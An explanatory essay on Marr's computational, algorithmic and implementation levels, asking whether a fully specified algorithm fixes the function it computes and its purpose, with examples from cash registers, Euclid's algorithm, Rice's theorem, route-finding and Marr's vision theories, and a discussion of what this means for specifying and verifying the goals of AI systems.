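# Whether a system's algorithm fixes its computational level: Marr's levels, multiple realisation and the goals of AI systems

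## Marr's three levels and the question of what fixes what

The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) argued that understanding any system that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output, and the procedure that turns one into the other. The implementation level covers the physical device that carries out the procedure. Marr developed the scheme for vision, and cognitive scientists and AI researchers have since applied it to many other subjects.

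One philosophical question about Marr's scheme is how far a description at one level determines the descriptions at the others. Two adding machines with quite different internal workings can produce the same sums, so the computational level does not fully determine the levels below it. It is less clear whether two systems could run the same algorithm and yet differ in what they compute, or in what the computation is for. This question has some practical importance in AI, because engineers choose many of a system's algorithms and would like to know whether those choices also determine its goals.

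### The gap Marr found in the study of vision

Marr came to vision from the study of nerve cells. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his posthumous book *Vision* (1982), he describes the optimism of the 1950s and 1960s. Physiologists had learned to record from single neurons, and some of those neurons seemed to have identifiable functions. In 1953 Horace Barlow reported cells in the frog's retina that respond most strongly to a small dark disc moving to and fro, the same stimulus that makes an intact frog turn, jump and snap. Barlow took them for "bug detectors". He later held that describing what each nerve cell transmits and how it responds to other cells would be enough to understand how the nervous system functions. Marr shared the excitement. In 1969 he had proposed that the cerebellum is a memory for motor skills, in which each of 15 million cells could learn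 over 200 patterns.

By the 1970s, Marr writes, physiologists had stopped finding clear new correlates of perception, and he had become dissatisfied with his own theory of the cerebellum. Even if it was correct, it was little help to anyone who wanted to program a mechanical arm. It implied that a versatile arm would need a large, simple memory, but it did not explain why or what the memory should contain. He makes the same complaint about the "grandmother cell", an apocryphal neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. If somebody found such a cell, we would know that it exists, but not why the brain has one or how to build one out of the cells that feed into it.

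Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT because he thought the best way to find out what is difficult about a task is to try to do it. Machine vision turned out to be very difficult. Important edges in a three-dimensional scene often produce no usable change of brightness in the image, while texture and uneven lighting produce many irrelevant changes. Researchers tried one edge-finding trick after another but could not prove that any was the best, because no one had stated precisely what an edge finder was supposed to do.

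Marr credits two pieces of work with showing the way out. Land and McCann's theory of colour vision (1971) started from the specific problem of separating a surface's reflectance from variations in the light that falls on it. It relied on the fact that illumination usually changes gradually across a scene, whereas reflectance often changes sharply at a boundary. Filtering out the gradual changes therefore leaves the changes that come from the surfaces. B.K.P. Horn found a parallel algorithm for this, and Marr suggested how neurons in the retina might run it. Horn's study of shading (1975) took a similar approach. It gave an equation relating the brightness of an image to the geometry of the surface, which can be solved for the shape if the lighting and reflectance are known. Marr came to think the colour theory was wrong about the retina, but he kept its structure, which states the problem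 separately from the algorithm and treats the neurons as only one way of running the algorithm.

The levels came out of long discussions between Marr and the vision scientist Tomaso Poggio in the spring of 1976. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, recalls that he and Werner Reichardt had already distinguished three levels in their work on the fly's visual system: cells and circuits, algorithms, and the animal's behaviour. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation, since he wanted the top level to include why an organism does something as well as what it does. Marr and Poggio's first joint statement, *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (1976), had four "nearly independent" levels, with one for particular mechanisms and another for the hardware that realises them, while *Vision* has three.

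### The cash register

At the computational level, Marr asks what the computation is meant to achieve, why that suits the task, and what reasoning lies behind the strategy for doing it. At the algorithmic level, he asks how the input and output are represented and what algorithm turns one into the other. At the implementation level, he asks how the representation and algorithm can be physically realised. His worked example is the cash register at a supermarket checkout.

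The register performs addition, which maps pairs of numbers to single numbers, such as (3, 4) to 7. The order and grouping of the numbers do not affect the sum, adding zero changes nothing, and every number has an inverse that, added to it, gives zero. These properties hold regardless of how the numbers are written or the sum is worked out. This mapping from inputs to outputs is the function computed, the "what" half of the computational level.

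The other half, the purpose of the computation, concerns why the register adds the prices rather than, for instance, multiplying them. Marr answers with rules that any shopper would accept. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying nothing along with something should cost the same as buying just the something. Neither the order in which goods reach the cashier nor splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately should affect the total. If the shopper returns an item for a refund, the net expenditure on it should be zero. These rules match the four properties of addition one for one. Marr says that they define addition, which is too strong, since other operations satisfy all four. Still, his reasons come from the practice of buying and selling, not from anything inside the machine.

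To build a machine that runs, someone has to choose a way of writing the numbers. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does it. The number thirty-seven can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary or XXXVII in Roman numerals, and each makes different information about it explicit. The Arabic form shows that it consists of three tens and seven ones, while the binary form shows its make-up in powers of two (32 + 4 + 1). Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, and the reverse is true of binary.

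The algorithm then has to suit the representation. Cash registers usually work with Arabic digits and the method children learn at school: add the rightmost column first, and carry when the sum exceeds 9. To add 37 and 25, one adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, which gives 62. Binary addition works the same way, except that one carries when the sum reaches two. Roman numerals have no columns, so one can instead pool the letters of XXXVII and XXV, trade the five Xs for an L and the two Vs for an X, and read off LXII. These different algorithms all compute the same function. Marr adds that even a single representation often allows several algorithms, of which one may be faster, another less sensitive to small errors in the data, and another better suited to doing many steps at once.

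The last level is the hardware. A child adding from right to left with a pencil may be following the same algorithm as the wires and transistors of a supermarket cash register. Marr also gives the example of a machine for playing noughts and crosses that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set. It runs a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose, which many people have also written as an ordinary computer program.

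### How independent Marr thought the levels were

In the first chapter, Marr sums up the three levels as "coupled, but only loosely". The task an algorithm must perform and the hardware it must run on both influence the choice of algorithm. But there is a wide choice at each level, and he thinks that explaining each one raises issues rather independent of the other two.

Marr returns to the point in *In Defense of the Approach*, the closing part of *Vision*, written mostly as a conversation with an imaginary objector. Asked whether the levels are really independent, he answers "Not really", but makes an exception for the top one. The computational theory is rather independent of the other levels because only the task to be solved determines it. The algorithm depends heavily on both the computational theory and the hardware. Nervous tissue, for example, might support parallel algorithms more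 readily than serial ones, while the digital electronics of his day might support serial ones more readily.

So Marr saw the dependence as lopsided. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had given the same ordering for the earlier four-level scheme, using the example of the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. The mathematics of the transform is the same on any machine, but the algorithm depends on the equipment. Someone with fast digital memory and adders will use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use an optical method. The problem determines the computation and, together with the mechanisms the equipment makes available, the algorithm.

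The objector in the dialogue then suggests that there might be two theories of a process, one much better than the other, and that neural networks might have no easy way to carry out the better one. Marr concedes that this could happen and thinks it already has, in the case of shape from shading. People are poor at judging shape from shading alone, and he suspects that the brain relies on simplistic, often false assumptions because Horn's equations are unreasonably hard to solve with neurons. If that is correct, the hardware has influenced which computation the brain performs, and "determined solely by the task" fits the theory of the ideal solution better than it fits what a particular brain is doing.

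When Marr uses "determine" and "independent", he is mostly concerned with explanation, that is, with where a scientist should look for the reasons behind a computation and how far work at one level can proceed without the others. Whether two systems with the same algorithm could be performing different computations is a separate question. He calls the levels "logically and causally related" and compares them to two descriptions of gas in a bottle. Nobody arrives at the laws of temperature and pressure by writing an equation for each particle, but the two descriptions have to agree, and scientists should be able to link them in principle, even where doing so in full detail is impractical. Two bottles alike in the state of every particle must also have the same temperature. The loose coupling Marr describes is therefore compatible with the lower levels completely fixing the higher ones, and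 equally with their failing to do so.

Later readers have tended to want the levels connected more closely. Poggio thinks the stress on independence was right when the study of the problems themselves needed defending, but that the connections between levels now deserve the attention. The entry on levels of analysis in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that philosophers who study mechanisms object more fundamentally to treating the levels as separate layers of explanation. They regard them as different abstractions from a single integrated account of how the parts of a system work. The entry still keeps Marr's point that saying what a system achieves, and why, typically leaves open how it achieves it.

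### The claim about goals

*Towards an Intentional Research Agenda*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Marr's levels to AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals people intend them to have. GreaterWrong's index page *Intentionality* lists it under the pseudonym romeostevensit, dated 23 August 2019. The post describes the computational level as what a system is trying to do, and claims that each level underdetermines the others. One can choose among many algorithms for a given goal, and an algorithm does not restrict which goals it can be used for. The post gives this as a reason for alignment researchers to look for a formal theory of intentions.

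The claim has two parts, one about whether goals fix algorithms and the other about whether algorithms fix goals, and someone could accept either part without the other. Three clearly defined terms help keep them separate.

One level **fixes** another when two systems alike at the first cannot differ at the second. Philosophers call this relation supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) explains it with a perfect forger, who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the placement of every molecule of pigment. Her copy must have the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original, so the arrangement of the molecules fixes the arrangement of the colours. A difference at the second level has to require a difference at the first; it is not enough that no two systems alike at the first have so far differed at the second.

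One level **underdetermines** another when two systems alike at the first can differ at the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a shopping example. Apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and you have spent $10 on some of each. The total does not settle what is in the bag, which might hold one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The contents and the prices, however, do fix the total. The total also rules out six oranges, which would have cost $12, so one level can underdetermine another and still restrict it. A single pair of systems with the same algorithm and different goals would be enough to show that algorithms underdetermine goals. It is a much stronger claim that algorithms do not restrict goals at all, and the post makes both claims. A further fact from outside can settle what a level leaves open. If you also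 know that the bag holds seven pieces of fruit, for example, it must hold three oranges and four apples.

To **recover** the facts at one level is to work them out from the facts at another. This can be impossible in practice even where one level fixes the other. The digits of 8,388,608 fix whether it is a power of two, but few people could tell by looking. In binary, the same number is a 1 followed by twenty-three zeros, which makes the answer obvious. Marr gives a harder case in the closing dialogue, where he says there is no point in trying to understand the fast Fourier transform from the transistors of an IBM 370, a large computer of the 1970s, because it is too difficult. That difficulty concerns what people can work out, and it doesn't settle whether the transistors, with their wiring and stored program, fix what the machine computes. These two questions are easily confused in arguments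 about AI systems, because a network that nobody can interpret looks much like one whose goals are undetermined.

### Two halves, possibly two answers

The computational level covers both the function a system computes and the purpose of computing it, so whether the algorithm fixes that level is two questions. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from inputs to outputs, so it would be surprising if two systems could share every step of it and still compute different functions. But the algorithm may not fix the purpose, since Marr's account of the cash register's purpose drew on facts about shops. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The non-redundant contributions of Marr's three levels of analysis*, hold that the computational perspective explains how a mechanism functions in its broader environment, and two copies of one mechanism can be in different environments. Similarly, the forged El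 Greco has the same colours and shapes as the original, but El Greco did not paint it.

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, traces the difficulty to the scheme itself. In a carburettor, physically identical valves can serve as a choke above the fuel jets and a throttle below them, so a valve's function depends on its context. McClamrock argues that Marr's step from the computational level to the algorithmic level conflates two changes. One is a change of grain, in which an activity such as adding prices is broken into smaller operations. The other removes context, replacing talk of numbers with talk of symbols and rules for handling them. Removing context can lose the facts on which a system's purpose depends, even though a change of grain need not lose any information about its inputs and outputs.

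Suppose someone uses the supermarket's cash register to total the votes from several polling stations. It still adds 3 and 4 to get 7, with the same digits and the same carrying. But the rules about refunds and piles of groceries no longer explain why addition is the right operation, and the explanation now has to come from how elections work.

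## Algorithms and the functions they compute

People use "the same algorithm" loosely, and in some ordinary uses of the phrase, the same algorithm can compute different functions, though it may seem obvious that an algorithm fixes the function it computes.

### Programs, algorithms and functions

A program is a text in a particular programming language. A mathematical function pairs inputs with outputs without specifying how to get from one to the other. An algorithm falls somewhere between them. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Noson Yanofsky (2010) imagines a professor who teaches a class an algorithm and asks the students to program it at home. If they work independently, they write many different programs for the same algorithm. One function can also have many algorithms. Mergesort orders a list by splitting it in two, sorting each half in the same way and merging the sorted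 halves. Quicksort picks one item, moves smaller items in front of it and larger ones behind it, then does the same within each group. Given the same list, both produce the same ordered list.

Yanofsky defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that express it, much as the logician Gottlob Frege defined the number 42 as the class of all sets with 42 members. The definition requires a rule for when two programs are "essentially the same". Yanofsky's examples involve small differences. Two programs may carry out two unrelated processes in opposite orders, or one may run a loop n times while the other runs it n − 1 times and then does the job once more outside the loop. He works out the rules in detail for one simple class of functions, but doubts that his list is complete and calls the decision about which programs are the same subjective. He notes that any such rule lies between treating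 every program as its own algorithm and treating all programs for the same function as one algorithm, which would make mergesort and quicksort the same algorithm.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no rule of this kind captures what people ordinarily mean by "the same algorithm". They discuss Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. The usual version uses division. Given 48 and 18, it divides 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12, then 18 by 12, which leaves 6, then 12 by 6, which leaves no remainder, so the answer is 6. The version closer to Euclid's own text repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, giving 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. Mathematicians call both versions Euclid's algorithm, but the subtraction version is slower,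 and a child who has not learned to divide can use it. Blass and colleagues think that whether the two count as the same algorithm depends on what one wants the algorithm for. A programmer may care about the running time, and a mathematician who needs the algorithm for a proof may care only about the idea behind it.

They also doubt that even one person with one purpose would judge consistently whether programs express the same algorithm. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers into place one at a time, and then merging the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper and insertion sort if there is only one stack, and most people regard those as different algorithms. Making the stacks slightly larger hardly seems to create a new algorithm, but enough small increases turn mergesort into insertion sort. If each program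 in the series expressed the same algorithm as the next, the first and last programs would also have to express the same algorithm.

Thomas Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, allows one program to implement several algorithms, some more detailed than others. Every program that implements Euclid's subtraction version also implements the division version, because repeated subtraction is one way of finding a remainder. But a program that implements the division version need not implement the subtraction version, since it might find remainders by long division. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether two programs implement the same algorithm with a distance between them. A chain of general rewriting rules turns one program into the other, and none of the rules ever changes the function that a program computes.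 The distance is the complexity of the most complicated rule in the simplest such chain. The two ends of a series like Blass's are therefore no further apart than its largest single step, however many steps there are.

Most of this disagreement does not affect whether the algorithm fixes the function, because nearly all the programs in dispute compute the same function. An algorithm fixes its function under any rule for sameness, coarse or fine, that never counts programs for different functions as the same algorithm. Everyday usage sometimes breaks this condition. Blass and colleagues ask whether a program that sorts numbers into increasing order runs the same algorithm as one that sorts them into decreasing order. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the first produces 1, 2, 3 and the second produces 3, 2, 1, so someone who answers yes because both use quicksort is describing one algorithm that computes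 two functions. The name "Euclid's algorithm" is loose in the same way, since mathematicians use it for polynomials such as x² − 1 as well as for whole numbers.

### Why a fully specified algorithm fixes its function

The claim that the algorithm fixes the function is true of a fully specified algorithm, one with every step, parameter and stored value filled in. For an algorithm that involves no chance and takes all its input at the start, the argument has four premises:

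1. For each permitted input, the algorithm determines the state in which the computation starts.
2. For each state, the algorithm determines either the next state or that the computation stops.
3. For each state in which the computation stops, the algorithm determines the output.
4. The function computed is the pairing of each input with the output that results from it, with no output where the computation never stops.

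In a fully specified algorithm, the input determines the starting state, and each state determines the next. Each input therefore leads to exactly one sequence of states, which either stops with a particular output or goes on forever. The function computed by the algorithm pairs each input with its result, so two systems that run the same fully specified algorithm compute the same function.

This claim is largely true by definition. Blass and colleagues use "sequential algorithm" as a technical term for a set of states, a set of starting states and a rule for passing from each state to the next, so the premises about starting and continuing are built into the definition. The substantive question is whether a given description is complete enough to satisfy those premises, and familiar descriptions often aren't. Even the text of a program can be incomplete. Blass and colleagues point out that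 in the language C, the compiler, the software that translates the program for a particular machine, may determine the order in which the machine evaluates the parts of an expression. In some programs that order affects the result.

Seiller finds a similar gap in textbook algorithms. The usual text of Euclid's algorithm contains signs such as "−" and "mod" (for the remainder after division) but doesn't specify their meanings or whether x and y are whole numbers or polynomials. He calls a structure of steps with uninterpreted labels a "syntactic algorithm". Such a structure can leave the function entirely open. For example, a diagram with one arrow labelled "do the job" is a syntactic algorithm on his definition, and every program implements it. Adding the meaning of each label and the kind of data it applies to gives a "semantically-specified algorithm", which does fix the function. Seiller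 also notes that an algorithm can leave open details that don't affect the result, such as which half of the list mergesort sorts first.

The sum 37 + 58 shows both the freedom in one direction and the lack of it in the other. The cash register's column method gives 95, with a 1 carried from 7 + 8. One can also start at 37 and count up fifty-eight times: 38, 39, 40, and so on to 95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives two equations that justify the counting method:

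x + 0 = x

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1

By the second equation, adding 58 is the same as adding 57 and then taking one more step, adding 57 is the same as adding 56 and then taking one more step, and so on down to adding 0, which the first equation covers. The two methods give the same answer for every pair of whole numbers, although they go through quite different states. Here the column method needs two columns and counting up needs 58 steps. With seven-digit numbers, the column method needs seven columns and counting up needs millions of steps.

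The column method cannot compute two different functions. Someone who forgets to carry will get 85, and someone who carries at nine instead of ten will get 106, but neither is following the column method. A register that drops a carry when it overheats is not following it either, at least on that occasion. Keeping the rules but reading the numerals differently does not get a second function from the same algorithm. If the 95 stands for votes rather than pence, the pairing of numbers is unchanged. If the numerals are read in another base, the numbers do change, but Marr's algorithmic level includes the representation of input and output, so the algorithm changes too.

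### Chance and interaction

Some algorithms involve chance and can give different outputs on the same input. Suppose a program takes two names, tosses two fair coins, and outputs the first name if both land heads and the second name otherwise. Given "Ann" and "Bob", one copy may output "Ann" while an identical copy outputs "Bob". The algorithm fixes a distribution over outputs, with a probability of 1/4 for Ann and 3/4 for Bob. The argument changes only in that each state determines a probability for each possible next state. Multiplying the probabilities along each path, then adding the results for paths that lead to the same output, gives the distribution. Both copies therefore have the same distribution, even when their outputs differ. Quicksort can choose the item that divides the list at random, but this affects only the steps it takes, and it outputs the ordered list with probability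 1.

Other algorithms take in information as they run. A cash register, for example, might show a running total after each price, so that prices of 3, 4 and 5 produce totals of 3, 7 and 12. Two such registers at neighbouring checkouts will show different totals because their customers buy different things, but they respond to any given sequence of prices in the same way. Such an algorithm fixes a policy, the rule that gives an action, or its probability, for each history of observations. The starting state and the first observation determine the first action and the next state. That state and the second observation then determine the second action, and so on for a history of any length.

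An algorithm that learns also fixes the function it computes. If a system changes its own settings in response to experience, its full specification includes the initial settings and the rule for changing them. Two copies that have had different experiences may respond differently to the same observation, but each would have responded as the other does if it had had the other's history.

More of a system's activity can also count as output when the system interacts with its environment. Blass and colleagues mention two programs that do essentially the same internal work but request memory from the operating system at different points. The programs can be treated as computing the same function if only the final answer counts as output, but if the memory requests count too, their policies differ and they can no longer be treated as expressing the same algorithm.

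### Fixed but unknown

An algorithm can fix a function that nobody can identify. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has not been proved or disproved. Suppose a program takes a whole number n and checks every even number from 4 up that is below n. It outputs 0 if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, and 1 otherwise. Given 12, for example, it finds that 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and 10 = 3 + 7, and outputs 1. There are only finitely many sums to try, so the program always stops.

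If the conjecture is true, this program computes the function that gives 1 for every number. If it is false, there is a smallest counterexample, and the program computes a different function, which gives 1 for every number up to and including that counterexample and 0 for every number after it. The whole program is visible and only a few lines long, and it determines which function it computes, but nobody knows which one that is. Intuitionists accept "either A or not A" only when there is a way to establish one side, so they would not assert that it must be one of the two. But even they can agree that two copies of the program will never give different outputs for the same n, which is all that is required for the program to fix its function.

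Rice's theorem shows that a difficulty of this kind affects programs in general. If a property depends only on the function a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Giving 1 for every input is one such property. In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) stated the result for the sets that a program can list: "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". He explained "completely recursive" informally as decidable.

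The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. No program can do this in every case. If one could, we could use it to write a contrary program that takes a program's text and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text. The contrary program would then run forever if the answer was yes and stop if it was no. Given its own text, it would stop exactly if it did not stop, which is a contradiction.

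No program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it computes the function from n to n². If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program P stops on an input i. We can write a new program T that takes a number n, runs P on i, ignores the result, and then outputs n². If P stops on i, T computes the squaring function. If P runs forever, T never outputs anything, so it does not. Given the text of T, the checker would therefore reveal whether P stops on i, without our having to run either program. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

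The same construction works for any property of the relevant kind. If a program that never stops on any input lacks the property, we can pick a program that has it and let T run P on i, then run the chosen program on n. T then has the property exactly if P stops on i. If the program that never stops has the property, the same reasoning applies to the property of lacking it.

The proof assumes that T computes a definite function, since otherwise the checker's answers could not be right or wrong. Rice's theorem therefore limits how far we can recover facts about a function from its program, but it is not evidence that programs underdetermine their functions.

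Rice's theorem applies to methods that have to work for every program. A commenter in the forum discussion *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* points out that it is easy to prove that a program consisting only of "return 0" stops, even though the halting problem is unsolvable in general. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also settle which function the conjecture-checking program computes. *Rice's Theorem*, a page on the Alignment Forum, adds that a method might work for a large class of programs without working for all of them. The theorem also does not apply to properties of the way a program runs. For example, one can find out whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps.

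*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) infers from Rice's theorem that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI that can run arbitrary programs is undecidable. This does not follow if the claim is about a single AGI, because the theorem concerns a question asked about infinitely many programs, and one AGI, with its code and stored values, is one program. The theorem does imply that no checker can give the right verdict on every system that someone might submit to it. Developers could still build a system in a restricted form that makes a proof possible, or find a proof for their particular system, though either might be difficult.

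The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), which argues from the halting problem that no program can check alignment in general, considers the objection that real computers are finite. A machine with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps without new input, it must have returned to an earlier state, and if it is deterministic, it will repeat the same loop forever. Waiting for that many steps therefore shows whether it will stop. For a machine with one kilobyte of memory, however, the number of steps has 2,467 digits. The theorem does not rule out checking whether a finite machine stops, but the check can still be impossible in practice. The amount of computation needed to analyse finite neural networks is a practical problem of this kind.

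### A route-finder and its target

One "algorithm" can serve many ends in the sense that a general procedure takes its target as an input. For example, a route-finding procedure might work on a grid with columns A, B and C from left to right and rows 1, 2 and 3 from bottom to top, with cell B1 blocked. The procedure receives a starting cell and a target cell. It writes 0 in the target, 1 in each open cell next to the target, 2 in each unnumbered open cell next to a 1, and so on until the starting cell has a number. Then, from the starting cell, it repeatedly moves to a neighbouring cell whose number is one lower, trying up, right, down and left in that order.

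With A1 as the start and C1 as the target, the numbers come out as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **1** | 4 (start) | blocked | 0 (target) |

The route is up, right, right, down, which goes round the blocked cell. If the target is A3 instead, A3 gets 0, A2 gets 1 and A1 gets 2, and the route is up, up. The instructions are the same in both cases.

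The general procedure fixes a function from a start and a target to a route. It does not fix a route for each start unless a target is given. If C1 is stored in the procedure as the target, the starting cell is the only input, and the procedure fixes the route from every cell. From C3, it goes down twice. A version that stores A3 instead goes left twice from the same cell. These two route-finders compute different functions, but they do not run the same fully specified algorithm, because their stored targets differ.

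A mechanical procedure can always build in an input like this. Given any program with two inputs and a value for one of them, it produces a program that takes only the other input and computes what the original would have computed with that value. Logicians call this the s-m-n theorem, and Doubrovinski includes it among the conditions that any acceptable system for numbering programs must meet.

The LessWrong post claims that an algorithm does not restrict which goals it can serve. Setting aside for now whether a target is the same thing as a goal, this is false for fully specified procedures and plausible but too strong for general ones. The route-finder accepts any of the eight open cells as its target, so on this grid it leaves eight possibilities for the function from starts to routes. However, it cannot accept an instruction to visit every cell or to reach C1 by the longest route. It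 therefore restricts the function from starts to routes but still underdetermines it.

### Where the code ends and the data begin

Someone might reply that the line between a procedure and its stored target is arbitrary. A programmer can have the user type the target in, keep it in a settings file, or write it into the code, and the route-finder will give the same routes. Doubrovinski describes a programming format that makes the line look especially arbitrary. Each program contains two blocks of code and a digit, 1 or 2, that determines which block the machine runs. One could describe the digit as a small piece of data or as the most important instruction in the program. If the blocks compute different functions, the digit determines which function the whole program computes.

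The target need not be a separate item in the algorithm. Suppose someone works out the best move from every cell in advance, for the target C1, and stores only the results: up from A1; right from A2, A3, B2 and B3; down from C2 and C3; and stop at C1. A system that looks up its moves in this table produces the same routes as the route-finder with C1 written in, but it uses a different algorithm. The table has no separate target to replace, so sending the system to A3 would require rewriting most of the table.

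The extreme case is the universal machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It takes a description of any other Turing machine and an input for it, and produces the output that machine would produce. Ordinary computers are universal in the same way, apart from their limited memory. If we treat the universal machine's own rules as the algorithm and everything else as data, then one algorithm can compute every function that a machine can compute, so the algorithm doesn't determine which function is computed. It does if we count the stored description as part of the algorithm.

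Whether the algorithm fixes the function can therefore depend on where one draws the line between the algorithm and the stored data, but the code and stored data together fix the function wherever that line falls. One can always count another stored value as part of the algorithm, but this doesn't make the claim empty, because only things inside the system can be counted this way. The claim would be false if two cash registers with the same code and stored data responded differently to the same prices because one was in a shop and the other in a polling station.

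It is unclear how much of a neural network to count as its algorithm. What a network does depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and networks that do very different things can use much the same procedure for multiplying and adding them. Seiller decides against counting the full list of weights as an algorithm, because he thinks an algorithm should be a description that people can understand and communicate, and much shorter than the program it describes. He argues that the proportion of programs with such a description tends to zero as programs get longer, since there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. Trained networks are not a random sample of all possible programs, so this does not show that they lack short descriptions. On Seiller's usage, a network without a short description would have no informative algorithm, but its program, including the weights,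 would still fix the function it computes.

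## What a computation is for

A fully specified algorithm fixes the function that a system computes. Marr's computational level also includes the reason that function is the right one to compute, which may lie outside the system. Marr never gave a systematic account of this level, and readers have drawn very different accounts from his detailed theories of particular visual tasks. The algorithm fixes everything at the computational level under some of these accounts but not others.

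### Edges and zero-crossings

In *Vision* (1982), Marr gives the formula ∇²G ∗ I as a precise specification of what the retina does, from an information-processing point of view. I is the image, an array of light intensities. G is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped weighting that blurs the image by averaging each point with its neighbours, counting the nearest most. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions, so it measures how quickly the slope of the brightness is changing. The asterisk means the filter ∇²G applies at every point.

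Suppose that, after blurring, seven points in a row have brightnesses of 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 8. One can estimate the second derivative at each point by adding its two neighbours' brightnesses and subtracting twice its own. This gives 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1 for the five inner points. These estimates change from positive to negative in the middle of the row, where the brightness is rising fastest. Marr calls a place where the sign changes a zero-crossing.

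Marr objects to calling a zero-crossing an edge, because "edge" suggests a physical boundary and so far he has only the zero values of a filter. "We have no right to call these edges", he writes, unless we can say why we do. Brightness can change sharply because of a shadow or a change in a surface's colour, angle or distance. Marr's justification relies on an assumption about the world, that most of these causes occupy definite places. If filters of several sizes all give a zero-crossing at the same place, it probably has a single physical cause.

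Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, assess three readings of the computational level before defending their own. On what they call the standard reading, the level describes a task by what its inputs and outputs represent. Edge detection, for example, turns representations of light intensities into representations of physical edges. Shagrir and Bechtel agree that this describes what scientists want to explain, but they doubt that it counts as a theory. Physiologists knew that some cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines long before Marr proposed his account.

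The philosopher Frances Egan takes the computational level to be purely mathematical. She holds that the formula is the whole of the computational theory of the retina, and that "it does not matter that input values represent light intensities". She calls talk of light and edges a "gloss" that connects the mathematics with the ability people set out to explain. Marr gives this reading some support when he prints the formula beside a cross-section of a retina and the circuit diagram of a silicon chip that does the same filtering, and says that all three are similar at the most general level of description of their function. But Shagrir and Bechtel cite his remark about edges against her, and the mathematics of the filter alone would not justify the word "edges".

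Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat both computational and algorithmic descriptions as sketches of a mechanism, which leave out structural details that a full explanation would fill in. The formula would then be a placeholder for the cells and connections that do the filtering. Shagrir and Bechtel think the computational level should not be grouped with the algorithmic level in this way, because the algorithm and the hardware both concern the inside of the mechanism, whereas Marr's computational theory also concerns what is outside it.

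Shagrir and Bechtel take the computational level to include both the function and its basis in the environment. The filter suits the task of finding edges because, in our world, light reflection often changes sharply at the boundaries of objects.

Their main example is stereo vision. An object falls at slightly different positions in the images of the two eyes, and the brain uses the difference, called disparity, to judge depth. It first has to work out which points in the two images come from the same point on the object. With four dots in each image there are 16 possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a matching in which each dot is paired with at most one dot in the other image and disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere. The images alone give no reason to prefer such a matching. These two conditions work because a point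 on a surface is in only one place at a time and most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer.

Shagrir and Bechtel then imagine a world of spiky objects, where disparity jumps almost everywhere. A visual system there might be unable to find a matching that meets both conditions, and if it found one, we would have no reason to expect the pairs to be correct. The system could have the same algorithm as ours, and so compute the same function, but doing so would no longer be a way of seeing depth.

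The 2015 paper by Bechtel and Shagrir adds an example from the control of eye movements. A network in the brainstem receives signals for the velocity of the eyes and integrates them into signals for their position, which amounts to keeping a running total. If an eye starts at 0 degrees and moves at 3, 4 and then 5 degrees per unit of time, for one unit each, its position goes to 3, 7 and 12 degrees. A cash register that displays a running total gives the same three numbers for prices of 3, 4 and 5. Bechtel and Shagrir explain why integration suits the brainstem by the relation between velocity and position, which is irrelevant to adding prices. One adding chip could do both jobs with the same algorithm, but addition would be appropriate for a different reason in each.

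### One mechanism for seeing and hearing

Philosophers have argued over a purer case of this kind, in which one mechanism serves vision in one creature and hearing in another. The numbers 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 8 might be light intensities at neighbouring points in an eye, or the loudness of neighbouring bands of pitch in an ear. The mechanism applies the same filter in both creatures and finds a zero-crossing in the same place. The zero-crossing typically marks the boundary of an object in the first creature, and might mark where a band of noise begins in the second.

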